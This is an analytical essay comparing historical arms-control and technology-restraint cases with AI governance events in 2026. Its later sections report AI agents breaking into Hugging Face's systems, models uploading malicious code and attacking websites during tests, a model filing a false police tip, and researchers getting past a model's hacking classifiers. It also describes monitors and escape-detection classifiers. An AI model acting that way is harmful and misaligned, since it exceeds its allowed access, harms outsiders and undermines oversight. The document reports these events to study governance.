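Governments have also used arms control to try to limit the scale of a nuclear war. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in 1986. SIPRI estimates that 12,187 remained in January 2026, a fall of more than 80 percent.

Treaties with inspections account for part of this, but the Cold War also ended during those years. In 1991 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each announced that they would withdraw thousands of short-range weapons without a treaty. Just Security's *Arms Control After New START* points out that no ratified treaty on strategic weapons was in force for long stretches of the Cold War. Treaties probably made deep cuts easier to trust and harder to reverse, while better relations made both sides willing to cut.

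Even with four fifths of the world's warheads gone, a nuclear war could still be a catastrophe by any of the usual thresholds. The climate scientist Lili Xia and her colleagues estimated in 2022 that soot from a war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. They estimated that a war between India and Pakistan, which together have a few hundred warheads, could kill more than two billion.

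The decline may also be ending. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) counts about 9,745 warheads available for use, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. The total number of warheads fell slightly, but only because countries were still dismantling old weapons. SIPRI expects the total to start rising, according to AFP's *World facing increased nuclear risk, researchers warn*.

### The bear at the fence and normal accidents

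A country can also start a nuclear war by mistake. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts interact in ways nobody planned, and tightly coupled, so one failure leads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow called such accidents "normal" because they follow from the system's design, even if they are rare.

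Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, were more hopeful. They had studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and thought organisations could run dangerous systems with very few accidents if they built in backups, trained constantly and learned from mistakes. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the history of American nuclear forces.

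One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. Around midnight on 25 October 1962, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence. He shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which rang at other bases in the region. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, the alarm was miswired and sounded the klaxon that ordered fighter aircraft to take off.

The aircraft carried nuclear missiles for destroying Soviet bombers. Their pilots knew that there would be no drills during the crisis, so they believed that war had begun. The intruder at the fence had in fact been a bear, and a call to Duluth revealed the mistake as the aircraft were starting down the runway. An officer drove a car towards them, flashing its lights, and they stopped.

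The incident fits Perrow's theory well. No one had foreseen that a bear in Minnesota could trigger the launch of nuclear-armed aircraft in Wisconsin, people had only a few minutes to stop it, and the alarm was a safety device. But people stopped the aircraft with a telephone and a car, so the outcome also fits the other theory. The aircraft were also defensive, so the most likely disaster was a nuclear explosion over North America, perhaps in an attack on an American bomber. Such an explosion might or might not have led to war.

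Sagan found other safeguards that created new dangers. In the 1960s American bombers circled the early-warning radar at Thule, Greenland, so that the crew could report whether an attack had destroyed it. In January 1968 one of these bombers crashed a few miles from Thule with four hydrogen bombs on board. If it had hit the radar and a bomb had gone off, commanders would have lost contact with both the radar and the aircraft meant to check on it at once, just as in a Soviet attack.

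Military organisations learned from nuclear accidents and false alarms, but each fix removed one cause and left others in place. The Air Force ended its routine flights with nuclear weapons after the Thule crash. After a training program made warning screens show a massive Soviet attack in November 1979, the air defence command moved such tests to a separate facility. Seven months later, a faulty computer chip costing less than a dollar caused new false alarms.

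Sagan concluded that the evidence supported Perrow more than the optimists. He added that officers had reasons to hide or play down failures, which made learning slower than the optimists assumed. His evidence is still compatible with good organisation reducing the risk. If checks catch 99 percent of dangerous false alarms, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63 percent. If they catch 99.9 percent, it is about 10 percent. Good organisation can delay an accident for a long time, but over enough alarms an accident still becomes almost certain unless the safeguards keep improving or the weapons come off alert.

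### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, making or keeping biological weapons, but it doesn't provide for inspections. The United States had already given up its programme in 1969, partly because it had nuclear weapons and saw little need for another weapon of mass destruction. The American decision therefore can't count as an effect of the treaty.

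The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its biological weapons programme. From the early 1970s, Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug and vaccine business, and the military laboratories together employed tens of thousands of people. They worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and tried to engineer antibiotic-resistant strains.

In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, because the Biological Weapons Convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site. The outside world learned the extent of the Soviet biological weapons programme only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992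 that the programme had existed, and a team led by the biologist Matthew Meselson later showed that the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

In this case the convention mainly changed the form of the danger, by moving a weapons programme behind a civilian front. It may also have done some harm, because countries that trusted the ban had less reason to prepare for an attack. It probably still helped elsewhere, because it strengthened the stigma against these weapons, and few governments have wanted anyone to know that they were developing them. But stigma gives governments a reason to hide such programmes as well as to avoid them, and historians can't count the programmes it prevented.

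Governments later tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention, but the effort collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that inspectors would miss cheating and expose commercial and military secrets. Such gaps are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) examined 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight at all. Countries concluded 17 agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

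Inspections helped to reduce the scale of the danger from chemical weapons but could not guarantee that nobody would cheat. The 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention created a permanent inspectorate, which confirmed in 2023 that members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. But Syria kept some undeclared weapons after it joined in 2013 and used sarin again in 2017.

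### The ozone layer with and without a treaty

Ozone in the upper atmosphere blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and damages crops. In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy this ozone. DuPont, the largest producer, said it would stop making CFCs if scientists proved them harmful. *Lessons from Ozone* (2026) suggests that the company probably never expected anyone to meet this condition.

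In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone layer over Antarctica was thinning severely every spring. An American satellite had recorded the thinning for years, but its software had marked the readings as errors. By 1987 industry resistance had collapsed and governments had signed the Montreal Protocol.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol originally required countries to halve their use of five CFCs and freeze their use of three related gases. Under those terms alone, chlorine in the upper atmosphere would have kept rising, so the treaty would mostly have postponed damage to the ozone layer. The treaty's provision for revision prevented that damage. Members review the controls at least every four years with advice from expert panels, and they have amended the protocol five times, according to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*.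 They have now phased out more than 99 percent of the production of the gases it controls.

Because the chemistry is well understood, scientists can simulate a world without the Montreal Protocol. Paul Newman of NASA and his colleagues did this in 2009, assuming that CFC production would have grown by 3 percent a year. In their simulation, 17 percent of the world's 1980 ozone was destroyed by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065. Arjan van Dijk and colleagues estimated in 2013 that the protocol would prevent about two million cases of skin cancer a year by 2030.

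These are the best estimates of avoided damage for any of the technologies here, but the assumption of steady growth overstates the treaty's effect. The United States and a few other countries had already banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, and governments would surely have reacted in some way as skin cancers increased. Without the protocol, the phase-out would probably have been later and patchier, with damage somewhere between the simulated disaster and what happened.

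The protocol also gave countries reasons to stay in. Members restricted trade in CFCs with countries that had not joined, and from 1990 a fund helped poorer members pay for alternatives. Atmospheric monitoring also exposed cheating. In 2019, Matthew Rigby and colleagues used monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan to trace new emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, to eastern China. The emissions soon fell.

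### Technologies that people delayed or gave up

Treaties are only one way to hold a technology back. *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists valuable technologies that people have slowed for safety or ethical reasons, including nuclear power, genetically modified food, human cloning and much medical research. Grace concludes that economic forces are weaker than people assume. Even without opposition, nobody made a serious effort to turn penicillin into a drug until eleven years after Alexander Fleming discovered it in 1928.

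The legal scholar Matthijs Maas argued in a 2022 essay, *Paths Untaken*, that such restraint is easy to overlook and more common in history than people think. His later literature review, *Advanced AI Governance*, separates attempts to introduce controls from the question of whether those controls worked. Controls were introduced in many of Grace's examples, but it is harder to show that they worked, since research can also stall because it is difficult or unprofitable.

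In 1971 the biochemist Paul Berg planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into bacteria that live in the human gut. Colleagues feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, so he postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and other leading researchers asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is made by joining genes from different organisms.

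As far as anyone knows, scientists observed the voluntary pause on some genetic engineering experiments. In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with precautions that depended on the risk. Riskier experiments would need more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them, and scientists agreed not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned these precautions into rules in 1976. It relaxed them within a few years as the feared dangers failed to appear.

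The strict pause therefore lasted about seven months. It hardly delayed the technology, since Genentech produced human insulin from bacteria in 1978 and American regulators approved it in 1982. But it did change how scientists worked while they knew least about the danger. It may have prevented no harm, because the experiments turned out to be safer than Berg had feared.

Scientists could see the promise of recombinant DNA research, but they accepted a pause because it was short, every competitor paused too and the new rules let most of the work continue. The organisers at Asilomar left biological weapons off the agenda. This was a serious gap, because Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, went on to use the same techniques on pathogens.

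Human cloning offers relatively little competitive advantage, since Barnett and colleagues argue that its benefits are decades away. The method was also dangerous, as Dolly the sheep was the only lamb born from 277 attempts. The ban has lasted much longer than the pause on recombinant DNA, as one would expect if restraint is easiest when it means giving up little advantage.

But usefulness can't be the whole explanation. One of Grace's examples is a vaccine against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s until the 2000s, even though the vaccine could have been extremely valuable, and the ban may have led to many deaths. Going without the vaccine, however, did not make a country weaker than its rivals. Military technologies are harder to give up because one country's restraint can make another more dangerous to it,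 which is also why the Soviet Union continued its programme despite a ban that others accepted.

### Do most treaties work?

Famous successes and failures may be unusual, so researchers led by Steven Hoffman and Mathieu Poirier of York University in Toronto looked for every quantitative study of treaties between more than two countries. They found 224 suitable studies among about 24,000 records, and 82 had enough detail to combine statistically. The analysis, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2022, covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence.

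Only treaties on trade and finance had consistent effects in the intended direction. In the other five fields (environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security), the team found no significant effect on average. Some treaties appeared to do harm. *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, Poirier and Hoffman's summary for policymakers, reports that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child was associated with more child labour. It suggests that repressive governments may sign such treaties for diplomatic credit, knowing that nothing will happen if they break them.

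Among treaties outside trade and finance, the only design choice that seemed to help was enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Oversight, transparency and complaint procedures made no measurable difference. Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?* that treaties also did better when few countries negotiated them, ideally fewer than about five. The effects were largest soon after signing, which he takes as a sign that negotiation itself changes behaviour.

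The finding that enforcement helps outside trade is based on only two environmental treaties. According to CTV News, two of the five environmental treaties in the study had enforcement mechanisms, and none of the 28 treaties on human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security did. The finding is plausible, and the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol support it, but the study can't show that enforcement would make a weapons treaty work.

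The problem of who signs affects these studies as much as it affects research on the NPT. A treaty can look effective because the countries that join already comply, or harmful because governments join to improve a bad reputation. A lack of significant results does not show that a treaty has no effect, especially in fields with few good studies. Averages also hide exceptions. A treaty that prevents one nuclear war in a century would be worth more than all the others together, but its benefit would not appear in the data for most years.

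Hoffman's team is still right to warn against assuming that a signed treaty works, and their study is a good reason to ask who would enforce an AI agreement. The study is a poor basis for predicting how well a particular agreement would work.

### Comparing the cases with AI

Five features help explain why some controls worked better than others. They come from a handful of cases, and it is easy to find features that fit known outcomes, so the comparison with AI is suggestive at best.

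| | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | CFCs | Recombinant DNA | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable inputs | Mostly | Hardly | Yes | Partly | For training, hardly for copies |
| Few producers | Yes | No | Yes | At first | Yes for chips, less so for models |
| Substitutes | Alliances, for some | Nuclear weapons, for some | Yes | Safer experiments | Partial |
| Visible harm | Yes | Rarely | Yes | None appeared | Smaller incidents so far |
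| Time to learn | Decades, with luck | Decades, mostly wasted | Decades | Years | Possibly very little |

**Detectable inputs.** Making a nuclear bomb requires enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that produce them are large and unusual. Biological weapons are harder to detect because a fermenter that grows vaccines can also grow anthrax. Training an AI model depends on chips that inspectors can look for, as the draft AI treaties propose, but anyone who has the finished model file can copy it. Wan and colleagues compare military AI with biological weapons because both use civilian equipment, and a model built for logistics can be turned to choosing targets. Controls on training could therefore work much better than controls on models that have already spread.

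**Few producers.** DuPont made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, so its change of mind mattered a great deal. Production of the most advanced AI chips is even more concentrated. Models are harder to contain because open-weight developers follow the leading companies within months. In *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, Scharre and Lamberth (2022) think a ban on all military uses of AI is probably infeasible, but that countries may be able to agree on narrower limits. An agreement could start with the few countries that have the best chips, and Hoffman's team found that treaties were most effective among small groups. But a smaller group depends more on outsiders not catching up.

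**Substitutes.** Companies could replace CFCs with other chemicals that they could sell at a profit. An American promise of protection gave West Germany and Japan much of the security that their own nuclear weapons would have provided. Specialised AI systems could supply many of the medical and scientific benefits of general-purpose AI without its most dangerous abilities, but they would not reassure a government that fears its rival's general-purpose AI. That government would need something like a security guarantee, or a share in the benefits of a jointly controlled system, much as the NPT offers civilian nuclear technology. Adequate substitutes will be hardest to find if general-purpose AI gives a decisive military advantage.

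**Visible harm.** Governments could measure the ozone hole, and they signed the Montreal Protocol before scientists had finished proving that CFCs caused it. The Soviet government hid the harm from the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, so the leak led to no reform of the Biological Weapons Convention. Misuse of AI may leave clear evidence, such as an attack or a fraud. Loss of control could be harder to see if a system behaves well until people can no longer stop it. Compulsory incident reports would help with misuse, but for loss of control governments may have to act on laboratory tests alone, as scientists did with recombinant DNA.

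In three earlier cases, the first mistake was survivable and there was time to correct it. The members of the Montreal Protocol had decades to tighten a treaty that was too weak at first, the IAEA corrected its inspections after Iraq, and the American air defence command moved its tests after a false alarm. An AI agreement could improve in the same way if early failures stay small and progress is slow enough for inspectors to change their methods between generations of models. The IAEA took six years after the discovery of Iraq's programme to produce its new protocol. The full-speed takeoff in Gan's model lasts 18 months, so an institution that learned at the IAEA's pace would finish its first revision more than four years after the takeoff had ended.

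## What AI governance has changed so far

Institutions have reacted to AI much faster than the IAEA reacted to Iraq. In 2026 the American government took two of the most capable AI models offline with a single order, and the two leading AI companies interrupted parts of their training after their models attacked outsiders' computers. Most of these measures caused delays of a few weeks, and the value of that time depends on who used it and for what.

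### Holding back Mythos and Fable

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the public because it was so good at hacking. It gave access only to the organisations in Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their own software. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes the main safeguard as classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each conversation and block requests that look like hacking. Anthropic set them to block many harmless requests too, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through.

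Public access therefore came about nine weeks late. Even with a full count of the flaws repaired in that time, we would not know how many attacks the delay prevented, because attackers would have found only some of those flaws. The restriction applied only to outsiders. Anthropic could still use the model in its own research, so the delay gave defenders time but did not slow development of the next model.

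Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Fable 5 or its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban included foreigners on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Fable 5 was available again on 1 July, after 19 days.

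The government acted because researchers at Amazon had got around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic and the administration disagree about how serious this was. Anthropic says the researchers got the model to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited a flaw. It says it then tested eight other models, including a small model of its own and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them could write the same exploit. On this account, the order withheld nothing that attackers couldn't get elsewhere. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* describes a much worse failure, in which Amazon and five other companies unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. The government had not published the order when lawyers examined it in Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic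 "Export Controls Directive"*, so outsiders had little evidence to judge by.

The order had some effects that lasted beyond June. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported method more than 99 percent of the time, although it also interrupts ordinary programming work more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its strongest models. Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

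The episode showed that a government can shut down a deployed frontier model almost immediately, which could matter a great deal if a worse flaw appeared. The order worked because Fable 5 runs on computers that Anthropic and its partners control. It would have been useless against an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The training pauses

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI did not find out for a week. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. This stage of training rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) confirms the pause and says the company kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. That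 run restarted on 28 August.

OpenAI slowed down a second time over Astra, an upcoming model that had played no part in the Hugging Face attack. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in the model. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company's Preparedness Framework, safety rules it first published in 2023, required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

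Unlike the two-week pause, which management decided on after an accident, the Astra slowdown applied a standing rule to a model that had not yet caused any harm. It is the best evidence so far that a company's written rules can delay a frontier model. But the delay was short. OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after the announcement, and Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company had built it with its largest training run ever.

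OpenAI used the pause to separate risky training runs from the internet, strengthen the closed environments in which models execute code, and extend its monitoring, which takes roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it monitors. The pause clearly helped bring about these changes, because the largest run could not restart until the new requirements were in place.

It is harder to say whether the pause made Astra itself safer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a test that tempted models to attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 percent of tests, and Astra never did. But the two models differ in many ways besides a few weeks of extra work, and OpenAI designed and ran the test itself.

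Anthropic said in mid-August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its risk report. Two weeks later it disclosed that it had paused some work. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, report that the company had suspended outside hacking tests of unreleased models and, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. By 1 September it had resumed most of the training.

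So both companies slowed down without a treaty or any guarantee that rivals would do the same. This departs slightly from the race models, in which a developer that slows down gives up its lead, but the pauses were too short to risk much of a lead. Faster progress can also make up for such pauses quickly. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did until October 2025. At double speed, a company that pauses for two weeks needs only two more weeks to reach where it would have been at its old pace.

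### Chip controls and distillation

Since 2022, American export controls have restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them, with the aim of slowing the country's AI development. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best chips do less work for the same energy.

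The controls on chip-making machines probably explain much of this shortage. But comparing two sites does not measure the gap between two countries, and no one can observe how much China would have built without the controls. The controls may also have helped Huawei by giving Chinese companies a reason to buy its chips.

Differences in computing power can also be a poor guide to differences in capability, because developers can copy some of a stronger model's abilities. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers, which saves much of the work of discovering how to produce them. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quoted a US official who said Washington considered distillation the main reason for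 China's progress in closing the gap. Two people who knew the Chinese developers described it as one factor among several. If the official is right, chip controls without controls on copying delay China much less than the difference in data centres suggests.

A longer American lead gives the United States more room to slow down without losing first place, and the AI Futures Project's domestic rules rely on a lead of about a year. The lead does not lower the risk of catastrophe by itself, because if American companies never slow down, it mainly affects which country builds the most dangerous systems first. The controls could also make an agreement harder by deepening China's suspicion of a joint freeze.

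### How the incidents came to light

The Hugging Face attack was one of several cases in 2026 in which AI models took unauthorised action on real systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a search that uncovered four such incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had connected them to the internet. One model, Mythos 5, uploaded malicious code to PyPI, a public library of software. Another attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

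The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its hacking tests. According to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), the actions included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project. Two involved an OpenAI model, and most of the others involved Mythos 5.

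A much smaller case shows how written rules can fail to prevent such actions. In a test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, was told to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia, had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the suspect's description, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the instructions forbade logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

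The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days later, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). They called the delay "unacceptable". They checked their records and found that the tip had gone to spam and never reached an investigator.

A spam filter that had nothing to do with AI governance prevented the false tip from doing harm. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's case for defences outside the model. Anthropic's controls did not help until long afterwards.

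Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this case with others in which Claude ran commands on a badly secured server or got around a restriction to reach data that required a fee. The company considers these cases much less serious than the hacking incidents and reports that they had minimal real-world effects. It briefed the White House and notified the government agencies whose websites were involved.

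After these incidents, both companies tried to shorten the time between a harmful action and a human response. OpenAI now aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes of a monitor detecting something dangerous. If they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the run. Anthropic built a classifier that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. According to *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the classifier blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. In October, Anthropic also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring works.

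Moving from a week to an hour would be a large improvement, and could limit some accidents to one damaged server instead of thousands. But an hour is only OpenAI's target, and it is counted from when the monitor detects something. The monitors rely partly on the reasoning a model writes out as it works, and Fortune (2026), in its report on OpenAI's new procedures, notes that this reasoning does not always reflect what drives the model's behaviour. Anthropic's internet ban protects outsiders from its tests, but customers use AI agents because the agents can act on real websites.

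Companies also keep finding failures they did not test for. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model trained for very long tasks misbehaved during limited internal use in ways earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, and then restored access with more monitoring.

### What the frameworks commit companies to

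OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is one of twelve safety frameworks that AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, where governments and companies discussed AI safety. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, so companies could have written much better frameworks without developing new practices.

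| Part of the framework | Median score | Score from copying the best competitor on each criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Reducing risks | 21% | 54% |
| Oversight and decision-making | 20% | 75% |

The frameworks were especially weak on the matters most relevant to an existential catastrophe. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept. Measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research still to be done. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" pausing development, and it was unclear who would decide. Some companies made weaker promises in later versions without explaining why.

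Stelling and colleagues scored written frameworks and caution that companies may behave differently in practice. OpenAI's framework delayed Astra despite its gaps, so these documents can have an effect. Anthropic's framework, which ranked highest, faced a harder test over how much AI is speeding up AI research.

In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said publicly that AI had sped up its research a good deal, but by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in a private version of the report. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 on one important indicator. METR thought "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk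 from the models it had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The review was part of a larger assessment, for which METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, interviewed employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), their central estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models twice as fast as before, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI caused about 80 percent of the acceleration. Including other developers' models lowered one of their measures from 1.9 to 1.4.

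The wording of Anthropic's report suggests that the warning point is a doubling. If so, measurements this imprecise cannot show whether the company has reached it. That gives whoever applies the rule a lot of discretion, and a company with a product to sell will be tempted to choose the lower reading. Five days after METR published its review, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It cited its expectations of future models, so METR's part in the decision is unclear.

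The public cannot check METR's conclusions either. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and publishing the evidence could speed up the race that the assessment was about. An auditor could avoid this dilemma by sharing the evidence with a regulator bound to secrecy. An earlier, more limited review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), appeared without redactions, although Anthropic could have vetoed the whole text.

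### Laws and voluntary promises

Two laws have given the frameworks some force. The European Union's AI Act places legal duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic" risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Under the Act's timetable, the European Commission could begin fining these developers in August 2026. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

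Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what would count as a violation in California. A promise to pause "as appropriate" is almost impossible to break, so a company can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. A fine of $1 million is also small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model. The European code partly avoids the problem of vague promises because it sets its own criteria for what a framework must contain.

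The United States has no mandatory national rules for frontier AI. According to Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, the White House relies on a voluntary arrangement that gives the government up to 30 days of early access to new models, while Congress is considering several bills, including one that would permanently ban superintelligence.

On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX made further voluntary commitments in a White House accord. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that they must set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose their auditors before anyone knows exactly what the audits must cover. By early December no deadline had passed, and the accord had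 not yet produced any audits.

### The case for deliberate pacing

Many people who build frontier AI consider these arrangements inadequate. In *Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 letter, employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They asked for the ability to slow down later, not for a slowdown now. They argue that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The 1,386 signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI.

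The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, found the letter's argument plausible but thinly supported. In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) accept that companies are automating more of their research. They cite evidence that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles about every seven months. In August they could not tell whether this automation had sped up AI progress overall, because Anthropic's own tests showed an acceleration but Epoch AI's independent tests did not. They also warn that slowing AI could delay new medicines and economic growth.

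Fist and colleagues propose a conditional rule for pacing AI development. The government would specify in advance which kinds of automated research are too dangerous, and the rule would push any company that crossed that threshold to move chips and staff to serving customers or to safety research. The proposal resembles the AI Futures Project's minimum compute shares, but takes effect only when the danger appears. Most of the 23 measures they recommend are preparations that would be useful even if the danger never came, such as at least $84 million a year for the government's AI testing centre and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify what it does.

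Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow down in a September essay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, he proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block dangerous training runs. A company with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

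The wait under Amodei's rule would interrupt the feedback loop in which each model speeds up the development of its successor. The restriction on Mythos Preview also lasted about two months, but it did not interrupt this loop because it applied to outsiders and left the company free to use the model in its own research. If the full-speed path to superintelligence took four models, four waits would add 8 to 12 months, close to the delay in Gan's model. As in that model, the benefit would depend on how much safety research people could do in the meantime.

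David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", in which established companies shape the rules to suit themselves. The suspicion is reasonable, since large companies can afford compliance staff more easily than new competitors. But a company that feared a race would also ask for rules that bind its rivals, as Dziuda's model predicts. The request is therefore weak evidence of Anthropic's motives, and the details of a law are more informative. A wait that applies only to much stronger models would mainly restrict the leading companies, whereas an expensive licence for every developer would protect them.

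Domestic rules also cannot bind China. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026, and Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", without giving details. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI. Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. In September, the two governments had announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The channel could prevent a misunderstanding during a crisis, but the other commitments are weaker than the Biological Weapons Convention, which at least put its ban in writing.

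### Measuring a change in the probability of catastrophe

The absence of an AI catastrophe in 2026 is almost no evidence that these measures worked. If the hazard was 1 percent a month and the measures halved it, the chance of getting from April through November without a catastrophe would have been 96 percent with the measures and 92 percent without them. At these rates, a record with no catastrophes would become 20 times more likely under the lower hazard than under the higher one only after about 50 years.

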